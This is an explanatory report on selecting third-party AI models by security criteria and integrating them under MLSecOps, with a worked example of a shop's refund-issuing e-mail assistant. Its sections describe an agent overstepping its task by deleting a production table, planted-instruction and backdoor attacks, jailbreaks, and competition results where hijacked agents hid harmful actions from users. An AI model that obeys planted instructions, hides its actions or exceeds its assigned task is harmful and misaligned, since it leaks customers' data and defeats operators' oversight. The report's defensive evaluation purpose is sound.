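# Choosing third-party AI models by security criteria and integrating them with MLSecOps

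## What is MLSecOps, and what does it mean to integrate a third-party model?

MLSecOps (machine learning security operations) is the practice of building security checks into the automated process an organization uses to develop, release and monitor machine-learning models. TechTarget's *MLSecOps* compares it to DevSecOps, which adds security to DevOps, the routine engineering of software. MLSecOps likewise adds security to MLOps, the routine engineering of machine learning.

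Most organizations that use AI rely on third-party models, which are models that a supplier (another company, or sometimes a single person) developed or published. Integrating such a model means connecting it to the organization's own data, software and users, and keeping that connection safe as the model and the organization's systems change. The organization inherits the model's weaknesses and usually can't remove them, so it has to consider security when choosing the model.

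Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle its customer e-mail. The assistant should read each message, look up the sender's account, write a reply and, if a complaint is fair, refund up to $50 without staff approval. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. The shop's software gives it the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and descriptions of two functions, one for looking up accounts and one for issuing refunds. When the model writes a request for one of these functions, the software runs it and returns the result. The shop therefore controls what the assistant can access and do, but anyone with an e-mail address can send text to the model.

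### From DevOps to MLSecOps

DevOps joined two jobs that companies had kept apart. Developers wrote software and wanted to change it often, while operations staff ran it and wanted it to stay stable. According to the textbook chapter *ML Operations*, the consultant Patrick Debois coined the term in 2009, when he organized the first DevOpsDays conference in Ghent. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the start of DevOps at the Agile Conference of 2008. In practice, DevOps added a good deal of automation. Continuous integration builds the software and runs a series of tests after each change to the code. Continuous delivery then makes each change that passes ready for release through the same scripted steps.

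Security teams at first stayed outside this arrangement. They used to come in once the code was nearly final and run checks that could take weeks or months (Boorman, 2018). In 2012, Neil MacDonald, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, and his colleague Cameron Haight proposed a remedy, which MacDonald originally called "DevOpsSec" (Atkinson, 2020, *The state of DevSecOps*). Shannon Lietz, a security engineer, did much to spread the later name, "DevSecOps". She told Beal (2020), in *Why We Need DevSecOps*, that she bought the web domain and wrote a manifesto with others. Debois also came to support the idea. In *DevSecOps Explored with Industry Experts*, Debois (2022) observes that security teams are now where operations teams were fifteen years before, acting as a gate at the end of the process.

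Under DevSecOps, automated tools check the code at every change instead of only once before release. They scan it for dangerous mistakes and compare its outside libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities. Practitioners call this "shifting left" because a project is usually drawn as a line running from left to right. *Identifying the primary dimensions of DevSecOps* (Zhao, Clear and Lal, 2024) reviewed 147 academic and industry works, and the most common definition it reports puts as much weight on collaboration between the three teams as on tools.

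MLOps grew out of a separate difficulty, the upkeep of machine-learning systems, whose hidden costs a team at Google described in 2015. *ML Operations* dates the word to around 2018, and the start-up ParallelM (2018) launched a product under that name in February of that year. Ordinary software usually fails with an error message, but a machine-learning model can go on giving answers that get steadily worse as the world changes and no longer matches the data it learned from. *ML Operations* describes an unnamed retailer whose recommendation model first raised sales by 15% and then, over six months, reduced them to 5% below the level of the old system. The staff were monitoring only whether the service was running, which it was throughout the decline. Talagala (2020), a co-founder of ParallelM, adds that a model that fails and returns a default answer can look faster than a healthy one. MLOps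 therefore added version records for data and models, automatic retraining, and monitoring of the model's answers as well as its servers.

The origin of "MLSecOps" is less certain. In *Introducing MLSecOps*, Neelou (2022) says he coined the term in 2017. Robust Intelligence's *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023) repeats the date, but it was written by someone who had organized a competition with him. The date deserves some caution because it would make the term slightly older than "MLOps", according to the textbook's date for the latter. Companies that sell security products did much of the promotion. One of them, Protect AI (2023), opened an online MLSecOps community with podcasts and a discussion forum in March 2023. Zhang and colleagues use "SecMLOps" for much the same idea.

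DevSecOps concentrates on code and infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes MLSecOps as also protecting data and models, including the ability to trace where they came from. This adds checks with no close equivalent in DevSecOps. For instance, Robust Intelligence recommends that the pipeline test how well a model withstands attack and stop the release if the result is poor.

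### The nine stages, and what a buyer still does

The most complete public description of the process is *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a white paper published in August 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The paper divides the life of a model into nine stages. It is written for teams that build their own models. A company that buys a finished model does only part of this work, so the right-hand column adapts the stages to such a buyer.

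| Stage | The work | What remains for the buyer of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Set objectives, identify threats, choose controls | All of it, plus the choice of model and supplier |
| Data engineering | Collect, clean and prepare data | Only the data the buyer adds, such as test e-mails and reference documents |
| Experimentation | Try out algorithms and settings | Comparing candidate models and instructions |
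| ML pipeline development and testing | Automate training and testing | The testing half |
| Continuous integration | Test and merge every change | All of it; a new model version counts as a change |
| Continuous delivery or deployment | Package and release | All of it |
| Continuous training | Retrain on new data | Usually nothing; the supplier's new versions take its place |
| Model serving | Run the model for its users | All of it if the buyer is the host, otherwise little |
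| Monitoring | Watch behaviour, then retrain or roll back | Most of it, though retraining is usually up to the supplier |

OpenSSF also maps ten threats to these stages, using a 2023 list from OWASP, a non-profit organization that catalogues software weaknesses. One of them, the supply-chain attack, comes through a component that someone else made. It appears at every stage except monitoring and is the only threat listed for continuous integration. The shop's model is itself such a component, so buying it instead of training one saves some work but hardly reduces the exposure. Instructions hidden in an e-mail, a threat in cases like the shop's, have no separate entry in the OWASP list and fit best under the general heading "input manipulation".

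### How an outside model arrives

There are four usual routes, and they differ mainly in who the host is, meaning whose computers run the model.

The shop can call the model through the supplier's API (application programming interface). The shop's software sends each e-mail over the internet to the supplier, which also hosts the model, and gets the model's answer back. The shop never holds the model's files, and its customers' messages leave its own systems.

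Some suppliers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A cloud company can then act as host and sell access through an API of its own. To the shop's programmers this looks almost the same as calling the supplier, but the shop now has two parties to trust, and the host may have compressed the weights to save money or put its own filters around them. (Cloud companies resell access to closed models too, which splits supplier from host in the same way.)

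The shop can also host the model itself. It downloads an open-weight model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, and runs it on machines it owns or rents. The e-mails can then stay inside the company, but the company takes on all the duties of a host and has files made by strangers on its computers.

The last route is easy to overlook because nobody at the shop chooses a model. The shop buys help-desk software with a built-in assistant. The software vendor picked the model, may replace it later, and might not say which one it is unless the shop asks.

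### The parts of a model package

A company that downloads a model gets a folder of files, the model package. It usually contains:

- the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. A model with 30 billion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 60 gigabytes;
- a configuration file, which gives the shape of the network (how many layers, how wide) so that software can put the weights in the right places;
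- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces that the model works with and turns each piece into a number;
- the chat template, a short script that arranges the standing instructions, the customer's message and any earlier replies into one long text, with markers showing where each part begins;
- sometimes program code, which the host's computer needs if the model has an unusual design.

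The package normally comes with a description of the model and a licence. Volunteers often compress popular models and repackage them for smaller machines, so the person who uploaded a package may not have trained the model. Besides the weights, the template and the code also affect what the assistant does, and an attacker could alter either without changing the weights.

### Four kinds of failure

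Opening a model file can run hostile code, because some formats for storing weights can contain commands that the computer executes. The best known of these formats is Python's pickle. Robust Intelligence warned in 2023 that most popular models still came in unsafe formats, though safer ones have since become common. This kind of attack succeeds before the model is even used, and it harms the computer and anything that computer can reach.

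Harmful behaviour can also be stored in the model's weights. Someone with influence over the training can install a backdoor that leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen trigger appears. In the shop's case, an odd phrase in an e-mail might trigger the model to refund the sender. A scan for hostile code would not detect this backdoor, because the file contains only numbers.

Attackers can also make a model misbehave without tampering with it, by giving it text crafted for that purpose. Any company that opens its assistant to the public has to account for this risk, whichever of the four routes it took.

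Finally, the supplier or host may go offline or out of business, leak the e-mails it processes, or change the model so that last month's test results no longer apply. It may not intend the change. *When AI Models Become the Supply Chain Attack* (Mehta, 2026) lists compromised updates among the ways a trusted model can start to harm its users.

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection are two ways to manipulate a model. Suppliers give their models safeguards, measures against misuse that they train into the model or add around it as filters. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should refuse. In indirect prompt injection, an outside attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking (an agent is a model that can take actions) and names e-mails, websites and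 code repositories as carriers. It works because the shop's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as one continuous text, and the markers between them are only a convention that the model may not follow. For example, a complaint about a late parcel might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to look up another customer and put her home address in the reply.

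The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection. The shop is the user of its assistant and the people who write in are outsiders, so injection is the greater worry. Usage of these terms isn't settled, though. NIST's taxonomy of attacks treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. NIST (2025) has since published a newer edition with a glossary.

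The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim in a given test. If the shop sends its assistant 1,000 hostile e-mails and 30 of them produce a refund, the rate is 3%. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. At least some attempts succeeded against every model.

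### How a model differs from ordinary software

Bought software also comes with hidden flaws and unreliable vendors, and much of DevSecOps carries over. Some of its basic habits don't.

A model has no source code to review. In an ordinary program, a programmer can find the line that approves a refund and read its condition. In a model, that decision is spread over billions of numbers, called weights, that no one wrote by hand, and Robust Intelligence points out that even careful inspection of them can't easily reveal a vulnerability. Publishing the weights therefore helps less than publishing code would, and a buyer learns what a model does mostly by trying it.

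Those trials give probabilities. An ordinary test of a refund function gives the same result each time, but a model usually picks its words partly by chance, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* summarizes experiments by the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, in which repeating the same attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. An attacker can easily send 50 e-mails, and if an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so this is only a rough guide.

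The buyer can rarely patch a flaw in the weights. Suppliers do retrain their models and release better ones, so Robust Intelligence's claim that "ML's bugs can't be patched" is too strong as a general rule. A buyer who holds open weights can train them further, but with little assurance that this will remove the flaw without adding another. An API customer must wait for a new version or change models. If the shop discovers that a certain phrase in an e-mail triggers refunds, its quickest fix is in its own software, where it can lower the $50 limit or require staff to approve each payment.

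## Which security criteria should decide between candidate models?

A buyer has most influence before it signs a contract or downloads any files. Ten properties are worth checking at that point.

| Criterion | What it protects against | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Users who want the model to do what its safeguards should refuse | A recent outside test of the exact version, plus the buyer's own attempts |
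| Resistance to indirect prompt injection | Outsiders who plant instructions in e-mails, web pages or files | A low attack success rate on the buyer's own task, with its own functions connected |
| Handling of customer data | Leaks, and training on customers' messages | Written terms on storage time, location, access and training |
| Provenance | A copy that someone has altered or mislabelled | A valid signature or matching checksum, and a list of training data and parent models |
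| File format | Code that runs when a computer loads the model | Weights in a format that can't hold commands, and no program code that staff haven't read |
| Supplier's security and incident record | Theft or tampering at the supplier | Outside audits, published accounts of incidents, a contact for reporting flaws |
| Version stability and notice of retirement | Unannounced changes and sudden loss of service | Exact versions that the buyer can pin, and a written notice period |
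| Logging | Attacks that nobody can reconstruct afterwards | Exportable records of every input, answer and function request |
| Licence | Losing the right to use, modify or test the model | Terms that allow the planned use, including security testing |
| Security of code the model writes | Vulnerabilities entering the buyer's own software | Scans of sample code in the languages the buyer uses |

Most of this list appears in guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with agencies from seven other countries. The Centre recommends file formats without executable content wherever possible, since these formats rarely have significant drawbacks, and a buyer can treat this as a yes-or-no check. Provenance takes more work to assess because a matching checksum proves only that the file is the one the publisher released, and that file may itself be unsafe.

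A model's resistance to attack depends on its version and settings. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. When attackers could use several messages, they succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and 43% with it on, so a buyer can't tell from the model's name alone which rate applies.

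Version stability can fail for reasons unrelated to the buyer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, after Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make it write code for an attack. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone for 18 days. The model returned with a new filter that sends some requests to a different model and, according to F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), also flags some legitimate coding requests. A shop that depended on Fable 5 would have lost its assistant during the shutdown and then received a slightly different version from the one it had tested. Approving a second model in advance is a sensible precaution.

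How soon a supplier tells the people affected by an incident is probably better evidence than a clean incident record, because a supplier with a clean record may never have looked for incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had affected outside organizations. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports that two of those organizations hadn't noticed. Anthropic told those affected four days after it had stopped the tests.

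### How the use changes the weights

No buyer needs all ten criteria equally. Two members of ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security staff, advise that checks on a supplier should increase with the system's impact (ISACA, 2025). A model's impact depends mainly on what it can read, what it can do, who can give it text and whether anyone can undo its actions.

A tool that summarizes published news for the shop's buyers reads only text written by outsiders, but it has no secrets to leak and no functions to call, so the worst likely result of an injection is a bad summary. Few outsiders can reach a programming assistant that reads only the company's own code, but the security of the code it writes and the supplier's handling of the company's code both matter a great deal.

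The e-mail assistant does badly on nearly every count. Anyone can write to it, it reads customers' accounts and it pays out money. The shop can sometimes recover a refund, but it can't recall a home address once a stranger has it. Actions on company systems can also be irreversible. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table* describes a security vendor's demonstration in which an agent told only to close a support ticket deleted a live database table. The shop should therefore give most weight to injection resistance and data handling, and none to the code criterion, because its assistant writes no code.

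### A weighted total against minimum requirements

The obvious way to combine the criteria is a weighted total. Staff score each model from 0 to 10 on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add the results. If the weights sum to 100, dividing by 10 gives a total between 0 and 100.

Alternatively, the buyer can set minimum requirements and reject every model that misses one, however good it is otherwise. The buyer then ranks the remaining models by weighted total.

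Financial firms face a similar choice when they sort their own models by risk. According to *Model risk tiering*, they use scorecards or, less often, decision trees, and both mainly make staff judgment more systematic rather than measure risk directly. The same is true of the weights and most of the scores below.

The shop compares three candidates, all invented for this example. Alder is a large supplier's closed model, Birch is a smaller supplier's closed model, and Cedar is an open-weight model the shop would run itself. The shop sends each model 1,000 hostile e-mails. The attack succeeds with 70 of them against Alder, 20 against Birch and 40 against Cedar. The score for resistance is 10 minus the attack success rate in percent, so Alder's 7% becomes a 3. All three have acceptable licences, and Cedar comes in a safe file format, so the shop leaves those two criteria out of the sum.

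| Criterion | Weight | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hostile e-mails | 30 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Handling of customer data | 25 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Supplier's security and record | 15 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Version stability | 10 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Logging | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Provenance | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| **Weighted total** | 100 | **72** | **66** | **64** |

By weighted total the shop buys Alder, the model that hostile e-mails fool most often.

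For the two-step procedure, the shop needs minimums, and it can calculate the most important one from the loss it will accept. Say it expects 200 hostile e-mails a month and can accept losing $500 to them. At $50 each, that is ten bad refunds, or 5% of the e-mails. The shop also requires scores of at least 6 for data handling and 4 for everything else. Alder fails at 7%. Birch and Cedar pass, and Birch scores two points higher.

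The two procedures give different results because a total lets strengths offset weaknesses. That's reasonable when the criteria are interchangeable, as when slightly better logs make up for a shorter notice period. But an attacker picks the weak point, and Alder's excellent logs won't stop a bad refund. With these weights, a model that failed against every hostile e-mail but scored 10 on everything else would total 70 and rank above Birch.

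Changing the weights is only a limited fix. If the shop raises the weight of attack resistance and shrinks the others in proportion, Alder keeps the highest total until that weight passes 37.5%. Under the two-step procedure, Alder can't win at any weight. Birch wins when the weight is above about 22%, and Cedar wins below that.

The thresholds matter more than the weights. Birch wins with any ceiling on successful attacks from 2% to just under 7%. At 7% Alder qualifies again and wins, while below 2% no candidate qualifies. If the shop raises its minimum for data handling from 6 to 8, Birch drops out and Cedar wins. If it requires a 6 for the supplier's record, it rejects all three. With the two-step procedure, the shop therefore debates thresholds rather than weights, which is an improvement because it can tie a threshold to a loss in dollars but can't do the same for a weight of 30.

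A sharp 5% ceiling rejects a model at 5.1% and accepts one at 4.9%, although no practical test could tell them apart. With 1,000 independent e-mails, the margin of error around Alder's 7% is about 1.6 percentage points, so even the low end of its range, 5.4%, is above the ceiling. With only 100 e-mails, the margin would be about 5 points, and the shop couldn't justify rejecting Alder. When a result falls near the ceiling, the buyer should run more tests before deciding.

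### Public scorecards

Few small companies will test three models with 1,000 e-mails each, but several organizations publish ready-made scores. RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is one of the more ambitious. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes its first version, which covered more than 40 models and was to be updated monthly. Each model received over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 hostile ones, and reviewers read its documentation. It then received a grade for each of six "pillars" (transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation) and an overall grade from A to F.

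The letter grade was based on a weighted total in which security counted for 25%, reliability and privacy for 20% each, transparency and safety for 15% each, and reputation for 5%. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) found totals between 47 and 94, with a median of 81, and suggested that buyers might set a minimum, such as 75. If the total is a plain weighted sum, a model with zero for security and full marks elsewhere would score 75.

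In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced a second version that lowers the weight of security to 20% and gives the other five pillars 16% each. Under those weights, the same imaginary model would score 80. "Excessive agency", meaning whether a system stays within its assigned task, replaces reputation, because the old pillar mixed up the supplier's history with the model's behaviour. The change is sensible, and useful for assessing an assistant that issues refunds, but a buyer must now check the supplier's record separately. The new version also covers agents and the servers that connect models to tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) calculates risk from the impact, likelihood and success rate of an attack.

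RiskRubric may be out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance promised a new version for the third quarter of 2026 in *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), but in early December there was no clear public sign that it had launched. Buyers should look for the test date on any report card before relying on it.

The new version is also meant to rely on several testing companies instead of one, with a confidence index based on how many of them contributed to a score. This should reduce blind spots, but it doesn't remove conflicts of interest. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Tumeryk, one of the official scoring companies, co-wrote the framework's concept paper. The Alliance does require testers to disclose when they rate their own or an affiliate's products.

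ReversingLabs, which sells software security tools, collected opinions of the first version of RiskRubric. John Carberry of the security firm Xcape liked it but warned that a score is valid only for a moment, and that suppliers could tune a model to the test without fixing its flaws. Gal Moyal of Noma Security, which helped build RiskRubric, replied that it rescans models when new versions appear and varies its attacks. Arnault Chazareix, an engineer at GitGuardian, was less enthusiastic: "Is it better than what most people currently do, which is nothing? Probably." Carberry also suggested rejecting any model that scores below a B for security or privacy. This follows the two-step procedure and is a better use of the report card than relying on the overall grade.

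Other scorecards also show how much a single number can hide or distort. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that Cisco's leaderboard gives equal weight to resistance against single-message attacks and against attacks spread over a conversation. By this formula, the rates that Conley and Chang measured give Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Amazon's Nova Lite about 54 out of 100 each, so both would count as "Fair". Yet single-message attacks succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini and 64% against Nova Lite, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 73% of the time against Gemini and 29% against Nova Lite. If the shop's assistant treats every e-mail as new, Gemini looks better, but if it remembers earlier correspondence, the longer attacks also become relevant. Neither rate is much evidence of how a model handles planted instructions that trigger a function, because, as Conley and Chang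 concede, their prompts may under-represent attacks that involve tools.

A model can also score highly on security because it lacks ability. AQtive Guard's undated *Model & MCP Risk Rankings* gave two tiny models with "tiny-random" in their names a security score of 73, one point above OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A model that produces gibberish can't follow malicious instructions, but it is also useless for work such as answering customers. Buyers need to set a minimum standard for ability before they compare security.

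Scores also change for reasons a buyer can't see. The security company F5 publishes a monthly index of model security. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* explains that the index accounts for how complex an attack must be to succeed, so a model loses more points when a simple attack works. In July 2026, F5 Labs gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 and Grok 4.3 only 16.25. A month later, it gave them 74.65 and 70.28 without explaining the increase. A buyer requiring a score of at least 70 would have rejected both models in July and accepted both in August. F5 adds over 10,000 attack prompts to its library every month, so part of the change may come from the test rather than the models.

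A company's automated checks can stop working if they rely on another company's risk index and that index changes. In August 2026, the security company Snyk replaced its risk index with a score from 0 to 1,000, and customers' rules based on the old index remained visible but stopped working (Cupovic, 2026, *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo*). A high number is bad on Snyk's new scale but good on F5's.

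*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The figure was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. It also published a minimum standard made up of attacks that other suppliers already defend against. FAR.AI calls this a floor, so passing it doesn't make a model secure, but failing it is a good reason to choose another model. The results are weak evidence for the shop, because trying to get a fraudulent refund is very different from asking for help with a bioweapon.

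Public scorecards are therefore most useful for cutting a long list down to a few candidates. To make the final choice, the shop needs to test those candidates on its own e-mails.

### Choosing a model or limiting what it can do

Some security specialists would say that scoring models this way misses the point. Even the best of the 15 models in Cisco's study failed against about 8% of the attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Cisco sells products for that perimeter, but its study isn't the only evidence, since every model in the public hijacking competition was also hijacked at least once.

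The shop's own figures support the argument. With 200 hostile e-mails a month, the expected loss is 200 times the success rate times the refund limit, assuming that every success costs the full amount:

| | $50 limit | $10 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (7%) | $700 | $140 |
| Birch (2%) | $200 | $40 |

Switching from Alder to Birch saves $500 a month. Keeping Alder and lowering the limit to $10 saves $560, and the shop can do it in an afternoon.

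Limits can also remove a risk that a better model would only reduce. If the shop's software opens only the account that belongs to the verified sender, a planted instruction can't fetch another customer's address, whichever model reads it. The same holds for attacks on the model's judgment. F5 Labs describes a technique in which the attacker gives the model a misleading moral rule to reason from, and warns that agents judging refunds are exposed. It worked on average 45% of the time against a small Llama model but 87% against GPT-5, apparently because more capable models follow a supplied rule more faithfully. A stronger model may be no help against an e-mail claiming that shop policy grants a full refund for any delay, but software that checks the order record before it pays would stop the refund if the parcel had arrived on time.

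Still, limits have drawbacks. A $10 limit sends every larger complaint back to the staff whose time the assistant was supposed to save. An attacker can also get around a lower limit by sending five times as many e-mails, unless the shop caps its total refunds per day. The assistant needs some power to be useful, so the model's resistance to attack still determines how often attackers can misuse that power. Models differ widely in this resistance. In Cisco's conversation tests, attacks succeeded about eleven times as often against the worst model as against the best.

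The table shows this too, because the effects of the two measures multiply. Birch with a $10 limit loses $40 a month, far less than the loss under either measure alone. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends a similar combination, in which the buyer first applies baseline thresholds and then adds controls for the chosen model's weak pillars.

For the shop, though, settling the limits first makes more sense, because they change the minimum requirements. With a $10 refund limit, a loss of $500 a month means 50 bad refunds, or 25% of the hostile e-mails. If the restriction on account look-ups is also in place, Alder then meets every minimum and has the highest total, so it becomes the right choice. If the shop keeps the $50 limit, it should buy Birch.

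## How is a model's resistance to attack measured, and how much do the scores show?

The shop is choosing between Alder and Birch based on their attack success rates, 7% and 2%. To measure this rate, a tester must choose a task for the model, a place where an attacker could put text, a harmful action that counts as a success, and a way to judge whether the model took that action. Each choice affects the rate, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

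### The Gray Swan competition

The most detailed public evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from the hijacking competition mentioned earlier, which Gray Swan, an AI security company, held over three weeks in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. Attack success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

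The organizers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 involved an assistant that could call functions, 15 a programming agent and 8 an agent that operates a computer screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The participant controls only the text of one marketing e-mail and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which function call they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so the organizers describe the success rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-message attack. Attacks succeeded most often, at 4.8%, against assistants that could call functions, the type closest to the shop's.

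A program checked whether the attacked model had made the harmful function call, and a language model scored how well the final reply hid the attack from the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks to count as successful.

That rule suits a personal assistant whose owner reads its replies. A shop loses money when the refund goes out, whether or not the reply mentions it, so the published rates are too low for the shop's purposes. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the attack in only about 24% of the cases where it took the action, so its published 0.5% corresponds to roughly 2% of attempts. Participants also found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a trial round),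 and on Gemini in all 37.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, and found a correlation of −0.31, which was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.74 and +0.29, so the competition can't show whether the link is fairly strong, weak or absent. Within Anthropic's family, the larger models did resist better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, while attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A supplier's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

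After the competition, the organizers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that attacks that work on many models exploit common weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A buyer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one will therefore overestimate the strong model's resistance.

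### Newer models in the 2026 rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The round in the first quarter of 2026 had 28 new scenarios, and Gray Swan made a benchmark from 1,130 attacks in that round that worked on many models. Anthropic reported the results in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model's release). The figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

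| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) took these figures as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases of prompt injection, though he considers it impossible to prevent in general. One of his readers objected that nobody has proved this, and that a model built to keep instructions and data apart might behave differently. Their disagreement matters little to a buyer choosing among the models on sale now.

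The company that published the table also ranks first in it, though it didn't write the attacks. A more serious reservation is that the attacks are fixed. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on its own models, so the developer can improve those models. A later model may therefore resist these and similar attacks without resisting new kinds of attack equally well.

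### Fixed and adapted attacks

A fixed test sends every model the same prepared texts. In an adapted test, the attacker watches how a particular model responds and rewrites the attack until something works. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early demonstration of the difference from January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested an agent running on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest attack then known worked 11% of the time. With the UK's AI Security Institute, they wrote new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in simulated travel, banking and chat environments they weren't designed for.

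CAISI's next well-known result concerned China's DeepSeek. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on leading US models. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The announcement was partly political, opening with the US commerce secretary declaring that American AI dominates, but the gaps were too large for politics to explain.

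The earlier scores no longer describe Chinese models in general. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model from another Chinese company, and none of the public attacks tested could hijack it. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office and hid attacks in e-mails, calendar entries and documents, each trying to make the model carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each model, task and channel, it tried 31 publicly available attack texts on one set of cases, then measured the most effective one on a separate set. This is a demanding version of a fixed test, because each model faces the known attacks that work best against it.

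CAISI then had an automated system write attacks for each model, test them and improve them round by round. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed US models. This test covered only one malicious task and one channel, with five runs per model, so the ranking is less certain than the result for public attacks.

CAISI doesn't explain why a model that resisted all 31 public attacks failed to resist adapted ones. The likely reason is that a model can learn in training to recognize typical features of published attacks, such as a fake system message or a claim of great urgency, and an automated attacker doesn't have to use them. The attacker can keep whatever wording brought the model slightly closer to the harmful action and drop the rest, so it searches for the weaknesses that training missed. Published attacks are available to everyone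 who trains a model, including Z.ai, but whether Z.ai trained on these particular texts isn't public.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the US company Reflection, shows a similar pattern for a fixed attack. It tested 11 open-weight models with a single planted message that poses as the user, in a simulated environment based on AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich. The message worked in none of 949 trials on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.1% of trials on GLM-5.3, 3.1% on Reflection's own model, Beam, and 32.5% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. But when Gray Swan attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that had up to 200 attempts per scenario, Shade found a working attack in most scenarios, although few of its attempts succeeded.

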